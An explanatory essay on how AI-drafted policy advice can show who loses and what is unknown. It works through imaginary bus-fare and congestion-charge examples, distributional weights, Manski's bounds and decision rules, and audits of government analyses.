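# How AI systems should present losers and unknowns in policy advice

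## What policy analyses do and what AI systems are asked to add

In a policy analysis, officials or advisers predict and compare the effects of a government's options. Ministers read these analyses before deciding on a tax, a road or a rule about food labels. Governments now also draft them with large language models, which are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. One proposal is that these drafts should show who would be worse off under a policy, which affected groups everyone has overlooked, and what nobody can know before the decision. The obvious objection is that ministers want advice and have little time to read it.

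Take a request that a transport minister's private office might type one evening. Bus operators in one region want to stop accepting cash, and the minister needs a page of advice by morning. The model could reply that she should let them: boarding would be faster, operators would save the cost of handling coins, and the region would be £6 million a year better off. Or it could give the same £6 million and go on. Some 60,000 of the region's million passengers pay in cash, and each would lose about £100 a year in missed trips and in the trouble of getting a card. The request leaves out children too young for a bank card, and people whose partner controls the only account in the household. Nobody has measured how many cash payers would switch to cards and how many would stop travelling. (The region and its figures are imaginary.)

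The longer reply can still recommend abolishing cash fares, and the shorter one may contain no false statements, but the minister knows more when she signs if she has read the longer one.

### The parts of a policy analysis

In a textbook for policy analysts, Eugene Bardach divides the work into eight steps, which are listed in *Bardach's Eightfold Path*, a page from California State University, Northridge. They start with defining the problem and gathering evidence, go on to choosing criteria and projecting outcomes, and end with deciding and telling the story. The resulting document has, broadly, five parts: a problem, options, predicted effects, a comparison and advice.

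A policy analysis starts by defining the problem, and losers should already appear at this step. The Policy Project's *Policy Quality Framework* (2025), the New Zealand standard for advice to ministers and Cabinet, says analysts should state who suffers from the present situation or might gain from a change, where, and by how much. How the problem is defined affects which options could solve it. For example, ticket machines at bus stops might solve slow boarding, but they would not solve the cost of handling coins.

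Officials then list ways of dealing with the problem. British departments follow the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, which is mandatory for proposals that involve significant public spending and also covers regulations. They cut a long list of options to a shortlist, which always includes "business as usual" as a benchmark. For each shortlisted option they predict costs and benefits, over ten years for a regulation. They value effects in pounds where they can, count those they cannot price, and describe the rest in words. An older passenger's loss of independence would probably be described in words, which readers can easily overlook next to figures in pounds.

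To compare options, analysts commonly calculate each policy's net benefit, which is its total gains minus its total losses, regardless of who gains or loses. In the bus example, 940,000 card payers each save time worth £10 a year, operators save £2.6 million, and 60,000 cash payers each lose £100. The net benefit is £9.4 million plus £2.6 million minus £6 million, or £6 million. People generally prefer to have benefits sooner, so analysts also reduce the value of later ones. At the British rate of 3.5 per cent a year, £1,000 of benefit in year five counts as £842 today. Analysts then vary the assumptions. The UK government asks for "switching values", the values a key assumption would have to reach for an option to no longer be worth its cost. In the bus example, the loss per cash payer would have to double to £200 a year for the net benefit to fall to zero.

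In their final advice, British officials name a single preferred option, and the Policy Project asks New Zealand officials to take a clear position even when it challenges the minister's first preference. But British officials should also summarise every shortlisted option in a table, with a column for effects on groups and places and a note of the key uncertainties. So official guidance leaves room for both a recommendation and an account of losers and unknowns. Human analysts already have instructions to do much of what people now ask of AI systems.

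The minister is one of several readers of a policy analysis. Other departments comment on it, and officials who approve spending look for reasons to refuse the money. When a government publishes a regulatory impact analysis, the formal analysis that accompanies a proposed rule, the people the rule would affect can read it too. A bus operator will look at the costs, and a charity for older people will check whether the analysis mentions its members.

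Many policies don't go through these stages in order. Laura Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes departmental teams that research, cost and consult on a policy for months, but also ministers who arrive with a confident view, and four men who settled a position overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. In her account, failure nearly always results from questions that nobody asked, especially of the people who would have to deliver the policy. An AI model could raise those questions with little effort, but it could also quickly turn a position like the four men's into polished prose.

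### Three demands on a model

The proposal joins together three demands, and a model can meet any one of them while failing the others.

Showing how costs and benefits fall is mostly accounting. A distributional analysis breaks down gains and losses by group, such as income band, region, age or occupation. In the bus example, it shows that each cash payer loses ten times what each card payer gains. The total hides the most when a policy consists of transfers, such as fines, grants and subsidies, because the payer's loss equals the recipient's gain. A policy could move millions of pounds from one group to another and still have a net benefit of zero. For this reason, the UK government lets officials leave transfers out of the cost-benefit sum but requires them in the distributional analysis. Some analysts also apply distributional weights, which count a pound for more when it goes to a poorer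 person. All of this needs data. If no survey records who pays in cash, a model can fill the table only by guessing, and readers can't tell those guesses from measurements.

Finding affected groups that nobody has mentioned takes a search, because there is no ready-made list to start from. Bus drivers, for instance, would have to turn passengers away, and the operators are unlikely to dwell on that in their request. It is hard to say when the search should stop. Almost any policy affects almost everybody a little, so a model could keep adding groups until the list is too long to be useful. The British rule that effort should match the scale of the effects helps somewhat, but an analyst has to think of a group before judging that the effect on it is small.

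Finding a group also doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to it. In 2014 the British Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation that transferred low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Gilbert recounts that the ministry went ahead quickly and without a pilot, even though probation staff, who would have to deliver the policy, objected.

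The same reform illustrates why AI systems are asked to state what is unknown. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit, although reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". After the reform, slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22 per cent more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The case shows that officials could have written down an important unknown before they signed any contracts. But it is a single case, which Gilbert chose because the reform failed, so it cannot show that a franker analysis would have stopped the reform.

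Caveats can also be lost between the original analysis and the final document. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes this happening with the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The original intelligence assessments contained expressions of uncertainty that the public dossier omitted or did not make clear enough. The official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion but called the loss of these warnings a serious weakness. Even if a model drafts a careful paragraph on unknowns, the final document will include it only if the people who edit the draft keep it.

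Success at one demand is therefore poor evidence of success at another. A model may divide the £6 million correctly among the groups in its table but omit children, or name a dozen groups but be unable to estimate what any of them would lose. A closing line saying that all estimates are uncertain takes no skill to write and gives the minister no information about cash payers.

### Three sources of doubt

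A sentence in a briefing can be doubtful because the model has a fact wrong, because nobody yet knows the fact, or because people disagree about what matters. This division is useful for a briefing because each kind of doubt calls for a different sentence. Van der Bles and colleagues describe many competing ways to classify uncertainty, some of which treat the values people place on outcomes as a separate category.

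The model's own errors have to do with how it produces text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes this process. The system splits the request into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Because the pick involves chance, the same request can produce different replies. The probabilities derive from the text on which developers trained the model, so a fluent sentence is a sign that the model has learned what such sentences look like. None of these steps compares the sentence with a passenger survey. Developers can attach search tools and checks, and officials can supply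 the survey, but the prose will be equally fluent whether the figure in it is right or wrong. Fourie and colleagues therefore advise treating output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. They add that whatever is absent from the training text will be largely absent from the output, which is relevant to overlooked groups.

If the model writes that 2 per cent of passengers pay in cash, when the figure in the operators' survey is 6 per cent, hedging doesn't fix the error. "Around 2 per cent, though estimates vary" is still wrong, and also vague. The briefing needs the correct figure with its source beside it, so that an official can look it up.

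No source records how many cash payers would stop travelling, because nobody has tried the policy on them. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish what we cannot know, generally because it lies in the future and depends partly on chance, from what we do not know but could in theory find out. The UK government similarly distinguishes the uncertainty inherent in forecasts from the uncertainty that research, evaluations and pilot studies can reduce. A trial on a few routes would narrow the estimate of lost passengers, but the uncertainty about whether a card network will fail for a day in 2029 is irreducible, because no evidence available before the decision could remove it. A useful sentence about an unknown fact therefore gives a range, the reason for the range and, if there is one, a way to narrow it: between 10,000 and 30,000 people may stop using the buses, nobody has measured this, and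 a six-month trial would help.

Readers can check statements of this sort only by looking at many of them together. In the Green Book's example, an analyst gives a clinic a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 140 patients a day, meaning a 90 per cent chance that the day's number falls in that range. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If the analyst is well calibrated, about nine in ten such intervals will contain the actual number, so a single day with 150 patients proves very little either way.

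Even if everyone accepts the trial's results, one minister may think that faster journeys for 940,000 people justify the losses of 60,000, while another may think that a public bus must carry anyone with the fare in their hand. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, counts this as uncertainty too. Its definition of deep uncertainty includes cases where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree how to value the outcomes. The label is defensible, but it can suggest that more data would help. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advising or Convincing?* that when a question has no correct answer, what matters is whose judgement the user is receiving.

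An AI model that reports 80 per cent confidence that cash fares should end is presenting a moral choice as a forecast. The minister needs advice that leaves that choice to her, and the Policy Project likewise expects advisers to identify the key judgements that the decision maker has to make. The advice might say, "If you believe every resident must be able to board, keep cash; if you accept that some will find it harder, end cash fares and consider paying for prepaid cards."

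Facts and values are not always easy to separate, because a technical definition can also be a decision about who counts. For example, the UK government defines social value as value to UK residents, so a foreign visitor who has only banknotes is excluded before anyone measures the effects.

Wording causes problems even after an analyst has sorted all this out. A briefing on a single region can state that 94 per cent of passengers already pay by card, or that 60,000 passengers would lose their way of paying. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording or presentation while the facts stay the same. It can occur in the minister who reads the briefing, and in the model's output when an official rewords the request.

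### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single study could settle whether ministers are better off with the longer reply. Theoretical arguments can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a policy with a positive net benefit may leave many people worse off, but finding out how often this happens requires reading real analyses. Audits that count how many published documents contain a distributional analysis or a range of estimates show what officials wrote down, but not what a minister heard in conversation or whether a fuller document would have changed her mind. These counts also allow models to be compared with human analysts. A model that overlooks a group has still failed if human analysts routinely overlook that group too, but it has not done worse than they do.

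Interviews, usage records and published disclosures can show which tasks officials give to models. They are less useful for judging the quality of the models' work, since officials won't report errors they miss. Benchmark tests, in which researchers give several models a fixed set of questions and score the answers, are much better for testing one demand separately from the others, and they can measure calibration over hundreds of questions. But scoring requires an answer key, and there is none for how a policy that doesn't exist yet would affect people who pay in cash. If researchers change only the wording of a request, repeat each version many times and find that the answers shift, they have good evidence that the wording mattered, but they may not know which answer was better.

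Experiments with people can test how the longer reply affects its readers. Researchers give different versions of the same advice to randomly chosen groups, then compare what the groups understood, trusted or decided. Random choice makes the comparison fair, but the results may not apply to a minister's office, particularly if the participants are members of the public who have nothing at stake and no operators waiting for an answer in the morning. Government rules and guidance show what officials must do, but not whether they do it or whether it helps.

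## Theoretical arguments for and against showing losers and unknowns

Suppose a city plans to charge people for driving into its centre. Commuters would value their faster journeys at more than the charge. Shift workers would lose, because they have to drive in before the first bus runs, when the roads are already empty. Bus riders would gain a little from quicker buses. The table gives the effects for each year, after allowing for the charge itself and for what the city does with the money. (This city is imaginary too.)

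| Group | People | Income | Effect on each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 60,000 | £60,000 | +£150 | +£9.0m |
| Shift workers | 30,000 | £20,000 | −£180 | −£5.4m |
| Bus riders | 10,000 | £20,000 | +£100 | +£1.0m |
| Everyone | 100,000 | | | +£4.6m |

The net benefit is £4.6 million a year. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether such a figure can justify a policy by itself.

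### The compensation test

Nineteenth-century utilitarians would have added up everyone's happiness. By the 1930s, many economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) likened the task to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. But most policies have losers, so economists who refused all such comparisons would have had little to say about policy.

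Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in 1939, and Hicks adopted it the same year. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes the test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. In the city, each commuter could pay £90, which would raise £5.4 million and give every shift worker £180. The commuters would keep £60 each and the bus riders would keep their £100, so the winners would have £4.6 million left after paying the losers, which is the net benefit.

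The test does not require anyone to pay compensation. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority. If the city does pay, nobody loses and there is little to argue about. If it doesn't, each shift worker is £180 poorer, and it is no help to her that the commuters could have paid. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, calls the test an artifice for separating efficiency from distribution.

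Hicks preferred the test because adding up different people's gains requires weights, and he saw no reason to choose one set over another. He pointed out that equal weights are just one possible set. His point also applies to net benefit as governments now use it. When nobody pays compensation, a minister who approves every policy with a positive total treats a pound as equally important whoever loses it.

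The test can also give contradictory results. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky constructed a case with two people and two goods in which both a change and its reversal pass the test. This can happen because the test compares the one distribution that exists before the change with every distribution that compensation could produce after it. The problem goes away if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies usually assume. That assumption is probably accurate enough for a city road charge, but less so for a policy that shifts rents and wages across a country.

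A defender of net benefit can reply that governments make many decisions, and that people who lose from one may gain from the next. If ten policies each cost a different tenth of residents £180 and give everyone else £50, every resident loses £180 once and gains £50 nine times, ending up £270 better off. A minister who rejected each policy because it had losers would deny every resident that gain. This is a serious argument against putting losers at the top of every briefing, but it depends on different people losing each time. If the same shift workers also lose from new parking rules and a clinic closure, they will become steadily worse off even if each policy has a positive total, and nobody will notice unless each analysis records who lost.

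### Counting a pound for more when it goes to a poorer person

Distributional weights bring income into the sum. The usual formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ income)^η

The parameter η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If η is 0, every weight is 1 and the result is ordinary net benefit. If η is 1, a person with twice another's income gets half the weight.

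With a reference income of £40,000 and η = 1, a pound counts as 67p for a commuter and as £2 for a shift worker or a bus rider. The commuters' gain falls from £9.0 million to £6.0 million, the shift workers' loss doubles to £10.8 million, and the bus riders' gain doubles to £2.0 million. The total is −£2.8 million, so the charge now looks like a mistake, although the forecast for each group has not changed.

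The total changes sign at η ≈ 0.65. At that value the commuters' weighted gain equals the combined weighted loss of the two poorer groups, so 9.0 × (2/3)^η = 4.4 × 2^η, which simplifies to 3^η = 2.05. The reference income cancels out, so it affects the size of the total but not its sign. A briefing could explain without algebra that the charge is worth having unless a pound matters more than about twice as much to someone on £20,000 as to someone on £60,000.

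The argument for weights is that money is a poor measure of how much a policy helps or hurts people. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, argues that an extra dollar does more for a poorer person, so the same improvement in a life is valued at fewer dollars when the person is poor. Unweighted totals are therefore biased against people on low incomes. Acland cites estimates of η between 1.2 and 2.0, which economists derived from choices about things like insurance and saving. The charge's weighted total is −£4.6 million when η is 1.2 and −£13.6 million when it is 2.0.

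Even with these estimates, η isn't purely a matter of fact. A decision about insurance shows how one person values money when she has more or less of it. To compare her with someone else, an analyst must also assume that two people on the same income benefit equally from an extra pound. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* lists this assumption among the main objections, since people have different preferences.

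Weights can also become extreme. At η = 1.6, a pound lost by someone with an income of £5,000 counts as £28, so about 940 such people losing £180 each would cancel out the gains of all 60,000 commuters. Critics call this the "tyranny of the poor". Acland recommends capping the weights at 5 and 0.2, which would raise the number of people needed to about 5,200, but admits that the caps are arbitrary. Political support for weights is also unstable. The Biden administration included them in its revisions to US federal guidance, and the Trump administration rescinded those revisions in 2025.

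Weights based on a group's average income can also be wrong. Suppose half of the shift workers earn £10,000 and half earn £30,000. Their average income is still £20,000, but at η = 1 their average weight is 2.67 instead of 2, and the city's total falls from −£2.8 million to −£6.4 million. Acland warns about this error and several others, such as using income before tax or ignoring household size. A model that applies the formula to group averages will make the same mistake.

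The critics are right that weights rely on contested values, but as Hicks saw, unweighted totals do too. An analyst can avoid choosing those values for the minister by giving her the unweighted table and the weight at which the answer changes.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Some economists accept that a pound matters more to a shift worker but still think a road charge is the wrong way to address that. *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) describes two camps. One would choose the policy with the highest net benefit and handle distribution through taxes and welfare payments, while the other would add a distributional analysis and let decision makers weigh it against efficiency.

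In the city, the case for using taxes is strong. Dropping the charge would spare the shift workers £5.4 million but cost everyone else £10.0 million, so keeping the charge and compensating the shift workers would be cheaper. Compensation also improves the weighted sum. At η = 1, taking £35 from each commuter and giving £70 to each shift worker would raise the total from −£2.8 million to zero, and full compensation would raise it to +£4.4 million. A minister who cares a great deal about low-paid people should therefore prefer a charge with compensation to no charge.

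The payment might not happen. A transport minister does not set income tax, and income tax cannot treat shift workers and bus riders differently, because both earn £20,000. Paying £180 to everyone in the city on that income would cost £7.2 million instead of £5.4 million. Taxes can also do harm, for instance by discouraging people from working.

Hemel (2025) argues that an analysis should count both the costs and the benefits of redistribution, or neither. An analyst who subtracts the cost of collecting £90 from each commuter, but ignores that the money is worth more to the shift workers, biases the analysis against paying them. Hemel thinks the choice between counting both and neither depends partly on political conditions, such as how far voters can hold decision makers to account.

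The tax argument is a reason to leave out weights but not the table of losers, because the finance ministry cannot compensate the shift workers without knowing that they lost £180 each.

### Exact answers from weak evidence

All of this assumes that each commuter would gain exactly £150, which nobody can know before the charge starts. Manski calls exact predictions on weak foundations "incredible certitude". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines six practices that the term covers. The city examples here are invented.

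| Practice | Meaning | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction that may be false | Councillors on all sides repeat the £4.6 million |
| Dueling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions | The city forecasts a £4.6 million gain and a motorists' group a £3 million loss |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Analysts pick assumptions to reach a conclusion they already want | The city tries several values for an hour of travel and keeps the highest |
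| Wishful extrapolation | Analysts use untenable assumptions to extrapolate | The forecast copies results from a capital with an underground railway |
| Illogical certitude | A logical error leads to an unfounded conclusion | A tiny survey detects no loss among shift workers, so the report states that they lose nothing |
| Media overreach | Reports of an analysis are premature or exaggerated | A headline announces the £4.6 million before anyone has checked the traffic model |

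In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) takes the US Congressional Budget Office as a leading case of conventional certitude. The office predicts how bills will affect the federal budget, and politicians of both parties use its figures. In March 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the reactions of states, insurers, employers and patients were difficult to predict, but gave no range. Readers therefore knew that the figure was uncertain, but not whether it might be wrong by $10 billion or $300 billion. Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure, with a single figure between them if the law requires one.

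Analysts sometimes get certainty by answering a different question. If nobody can say what shift workers would do, a study may instead report, to the nearest second, how much faster cars now cross one bridge. The measurement is sound, but it doesn't answer the minister's question. Manski calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude.

In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) criticises two American climate reports from 2025 for comparing policies qualitatively, which leaves readers unable to set costs against benefits. One, by the National Academies, set out the harm from greenhouse gases and did not discuss the cost of cutting them. The other, which the Department of Energy commissioned from five scientists known as contrarians, stressed the cost and played down the harm. A sentence such as "some shift workers may be adversely affected" has the same weakness. It names a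 loser without giving the size of the loss, so a minister can't weigh it against £9.0 million.

The Department of Energy report is also a warning for people who want more uncertainty in policy advice, because a briefing that is frank about unknowns on only one side of a policy question is still advocacy. By Manski's account, the report gave sustained attention to uncertainty and quantified it. For example, it noted that climate models' estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide range from 1.8°C to 5.7°C. Yet he finds that it relentlessly portrayed mainstream research as biased towards aggressive policies. Opponents of the congestion charge could use uncertainty in the same way, by dwelling on every doubt about the commuters' gain and none about the shift workers' loss.

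### Bounds

Manski's alternative is to start with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept, and to report the full range of answers consistent with those assumptions and the data. Suppose the city asks its commuters whether the charge would save them ten minutes a day. Eighty per cent reply, and 60 per cent of those say yes, which is 48 per cent of everyone asked. The true share lies between a lower bound of 48 per cent, if everyone who did not reply would have said no, and an upper bound of 68 per cent, if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow these bounds, because the gap comes from missing answers.

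An analyst who wants an exact figure can assume that the people who did not reply resemble those who did, and report 60 per cent. The assumption may be right, but nothing in the survey supports it. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

Several weak sources can together give a narrower range than any one of them. A traffic model might put the gain for each commuter at £20 to £200, while results from a similar city might put it at £50 to £300. If the analysts trust both, only the values from £50 to £200 remain. The charge's unweighted net benefit then ranges from −£1.4 million to +£7.6 million, and is positive if each commuter gains more than about £73.

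The standard objection to honest bounds is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but later decided that its results were too wide to be useful. That is sometimes true, but a wide range may still settle a decision, and if it doesn't, the minister has learned that the evidence cannot settle it.

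### Choosing when the range includes zero

If the minister treats every gain from £50 to £200 as equally likely, she can use the average, £125. The expected net benefit is then £3.1 million, and she should adopt the charge. If she sees no basis for assigning probabilities, she can use a rule based only on the two ends of the range.

| Decision | Commuters gain £50 | Commuters gain £200 | Worst result | Largest regret |
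|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the charge | −£1.4m | +£7.6m | −£1.4m | £1.4m |
| Reject the charge | £0 | £0 | £0 | £7.6m |

Under maximin, the minister chooses the option whose worst result is best. Rejecting the charge can never do worse than zero, so she rejects it. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far a decision falls short of the best one given the true facts. If she adopts the charge and commuters gain only £50, she will have done £1.4 million worse than she could have. If she rejects it and they would have gained £200, she will have missed £7.6 million. She therefore adopts the charge.

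Two sensible rules therefore lead to opposite recommendations from the same evidence. Manski generally favours minimax regret, but accepts that when neither option is better in every case, a choice can be reasonable but not provably optimal. An adviser who reports that "the analysis supports" the charge omits the rule that produced this result.

If the minister can choose to charge in only part of the city, and costs and benefits shrink in proportion, partial coverage minimises the largest possible regret. When the charge covers a share *s* of the city, the regret is £1.4 million × *s* if commuters gain £50, and £7.6 million × (1 − *s*) if they gain £200. The larger of these is lowest when the two are equal, at *s* = 7.6 ÷ 9.0, or about 84 per cent. The largest possible regret then falls from £1.4 million to about £1.2 million, and the city can compare areas with and without the charge to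 find out what commuters gain.

The saving is small, and the assumption of proportional effects is doubtful for traffic, since drivers may move to the streets without a charge. Drawing the areas by lot is also open to an objection of fairness. Manski notes that this treats equal people equally beforehand, because all have the same chance, but not afterwards. Democracies mostly insist on equal treatment afterwards, as with income tax. They do accept lotteries for jury service and random tax audits, but a shift worker who pays £180 more than her neighbour across the road may not be persuaded by the comparison with jury service.

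With the weights restored at η = 1, the total runs from −£6.8 million to −£0.8 million. Rejecting the charge is better whatever the commuters gain, so rejection is the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret, and the best share of the city to cover is zero. A minister who accepts these weights has no reason to pay for a better traffic study, because her value judgement settles the decision on the charge as it stands, whatever the study finds within the bounds.

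This is not true for every minister. The whole range is negative only when η exceeds about 0.91, meaning that a pound matters more than 2.7 times as much to a shift worker as to a commuter. At lower values of η, the decision can still depend on how much commuters gain, so a study might be worth the money.

The minister can choose η herself, but she has to wait to find out what commuters gain. Treating η as one more unknown and reporting a single range, from −£6.8 million to +£7.6 million for values of η between 0 and 1, would be correct but would hide this useful distinction from her. Manski and two colleagues did something similar in a climate study, which gave an interval for the rate used to discount costs and benefits to later generations, partly because people disagree about the rate on principle.

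### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The rules for choosing depend heavily on where the range ends. If the commuters' gain could be at most £90, the best result would be +£1.0 million, and minimax regret would reject the charge. Somebody has to decide which values are possible, and until recently the theory let them classify each value only as possible or impossible.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to soften this. In an earlier paper on decisions made with AI, they had suggested that intelligence might be the ability to draw up a realistic list of possibilities without assuming too much or throwing away good information. They now say this was too loose to guide anyone. They propose giving each possibility a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, according to how firmly it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, degrees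 of membership need not add up to one, so an analyst can change one without changing the others.

In the city, suppose one engineer warns that drivers avoiding the centre could jam the ring road and leave each commuter £100 worse off. The charge would then lose £10.4 million. If the analysts leave this possibility out, minimax regret leads them to recommend the charge. If they include it fully, the largest regret from adopting the charge is £10.4 million, more than the £7.6 million from rejecting it, so they recommend rejection. The new method multiplies the regret by the possibility's degree of membership. At 0.5, the ring-road case counts as £5.2 million and they still recommend the charge. Above about 0.73, it counts as more than £7.6 million and they recommend rejection.

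Dominitz and Manski propose a few tests that a sensible rule should pass. One is that a possibility with zero membership should have no influence. Minimax regret passes all their tests, but maximin often fails when they multiply its results by membership. Any result multiplied by zero is zero, so if all the real possibilities have positive results, the impossible one becomes the worst case for every option and the options tie. The new weights usually change nothing for someone who maximises expected benefit, since she can rescale them to add up to one and treat them as probabilities.

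The larger change is an entry for possibilities nobody has thought of. Manski's earlier climate work assumed that one of six climate models was correct, and the new paper states that this assumption is unjustified. Nobody can describe an unlisted possibility, but analysts may be able to put an upper limit on the damage it could do. Suppose they judge that a surprise could make the charge up to £20 million worse than having no charge, and could not make it better. With a membership of 0.2, the £20 million counts as £4 million, and minimax regret still favours the charge. At 0.38 or above, it rejects the charge. This puts the precautionary principle, the idea of favouring safe options over ones open to nasty surprises, in a form that people can check and dispute.

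The weak point is the source of the membership values, because no event could show that a membership of 0.5 should have been 0.8. By contrast, if an analyst keeps giving 90 per cent ranges, events will eventually show whether she is well calibrated. Dominitz and Manski leave open whether real decision makers will find the idea useful, and plan to ask them. For now, if a model's draft gives "unknown risks" a membership of 0.2, the official who receives it should treat the figure as an assumption and ask at what value the advice would change.

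### One answer or a map of options

Even if analysts can calculate all of this, they still need a reason to show it to a minister. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision maker's choices, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or clarify them. The policy researcher Andy Stirling argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should resist pressure to reduce their advice to one recommendation, and instead show how the answer depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

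Pielke does not recommend brokering when people share a goal and the facts are fairly clear. When a tornado is approaching, for example, people need the facts, not a list of options. The congestion charge is different because the people affected disagree about what the city owes its shift workers.

Practical advisers object more bluntly to showing unknowns. In an anecdote Manski repeats, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers three excuses for this kind of certitude.

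Manski finds little support in psychology for the idea that people can't cope with uncertainty, which is one excuse for leaving out unknowns. Severe intolerance of uncertainty is a feature of generalised anxiety disorder, which surveys suggest affects between 3 and 7 per cent of people at some point in their lives. Studies of overconfidence find that people claim to know more than they do, but not that they treat uncertain things as certain. This is enough to reject the claim that people in general need false precision, but it is weaker evidence about busy ministers, who may understand a range and still skip the paragraph that contains it.

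Another excuse is that a single figure makes deciding easier. Manski partly accepts this: when a decision maker has high confidence in one forecast and further analysis is costly, the analysis may not be worth doing. The congestion charge can be such a case. Suppose the minister counts all pounds equally and goes by expected benefit. If she gives the £150 forecast only a 24 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise assumes the worst, £50, the charge still comes out slightly ahead. She could have decided correctly from the £4.6 million alone, but she couldn't have known that unless someone had checked the range. And a minister who acts as if £150 were certain will see no reason to run a trial or to start with part of the city.

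The last excuse is that organisations need an agreed number to work together. Manski accepts this for accounting. The United States cannot divide seats in the House of Representatives without one population figure for each state, and the city cannot write a budget with a range in the revenue line. But he argues that accountants can use an agreed estimate and still publish how they made it and how far it might be wrong.

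A harder objection is that a map of options isn't neutral either. Whoever draws it decides which options, groups and ranges appear, and a reader may trust it more because it seems to recommend nothing. An adviser can also use a map to avoid blame. Manski would have society set the values and researchers set the range of possible facts. That is a good rule for η and for the commuters' gain, but it doesn't settle who decides whether shift workers deserve their own row in the table.

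Maps can also get long. Three values of η, three forecasts and two decision rules make 18 combinations, too many for a minister to read. In this example the adviser can replace them with one condition and still leave the value judgement to the minister. The charge is worth adopting if she expects each commuter to gain more than about £73 multiplied by how many times more a pound matters to a shift worker than to a commuter. The threshold is £73 if a pound matters equally to both, £147 if it matters twice as much to the shift worker, and £220 if it matters three times as much. The evidence doesn't support a gain as high as £220. The condition is this short because the example has only two income levels and one unknown. With six unknowns, the adviser couldn't reduce the map to one sentence and would have to choose which unknowns to tell the minister about.

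## Audits of policy analyses written by people

Researchers have audited hundreds of analyses that officials wrote, and their counts give a standard for judging AI drafts.

### How often officials show who gains and who loses

Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, collected 907 analyses of policies that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union proposed between 2016 and 2020, generally excluding taxes and public spending. A passing mention of fairness did not count as covering a group; an analysis counted only if its authors examined, in words or figures, how the policy's effects would fall on particular people.

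The researchers read only some of the 907 analyses closely. For the United States, they read those that put money values on at least some benefits and some costs, assuming that these were the most likely to cover population groups as well. For the other two, they read the documents that contained the word "distributional" or "equality". As a check, they read 20 British analyses that contained neither word and found no distributional analysis of a population group.

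| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses collected | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Picked out for reading | 54 | 92 | 98 |
| Covered a group of people | 17 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 15 (7%) |
| Estimated a group's net benefit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The American figure of 9 per cent may be too low, because the researchers counted 155 analyses they hadn't read as ignoring groups. They could find only 45 of the 54 analyses they had picked out, and 17 of those (38 per cent) covered a group. The percentages also can't be used to rank the three governments, because British departments analyse every proposed policy, however small, while American agencies analyse only significant ones.

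The row on net benefits is more reliable, because officials can't calculate a group's net benefit without putting a money value on the policy's effects. They estimated whether a group would end up better or worse off overall in only three of 907 cases. Two concern an American limit on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and its later withdrawal. The third is a European analysis of exposure limits for carcinogens at work, which covers costs and benefits for companies, the public sector, and workers and their families.

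Partial figures were more common. Of the analyses that covered a group, 16 of the 17 American ones, 12 of the 15 European ones and about a fifth of the British ones gave at least one cost or benefit for a group, sometimes small businesses. Giving only the costs or only the benefits can mislead. In the city with the congestion charge, a table of who pays would list commuters as losers, although each has a net gain of £150.

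The analyses mostly mentioned groups that laws and guidance already name. American officials often wrote about minority and low-income communities because presidential orders on "environmental justice" required them to check whether pollution fell unfairly on those communities. British departments must consider nine characteristics under the Equality Act 2010, including age, disability, race and religion, but not income. No law lists bus passengers who pay in cash, so an official could work through every required category and still miss them.

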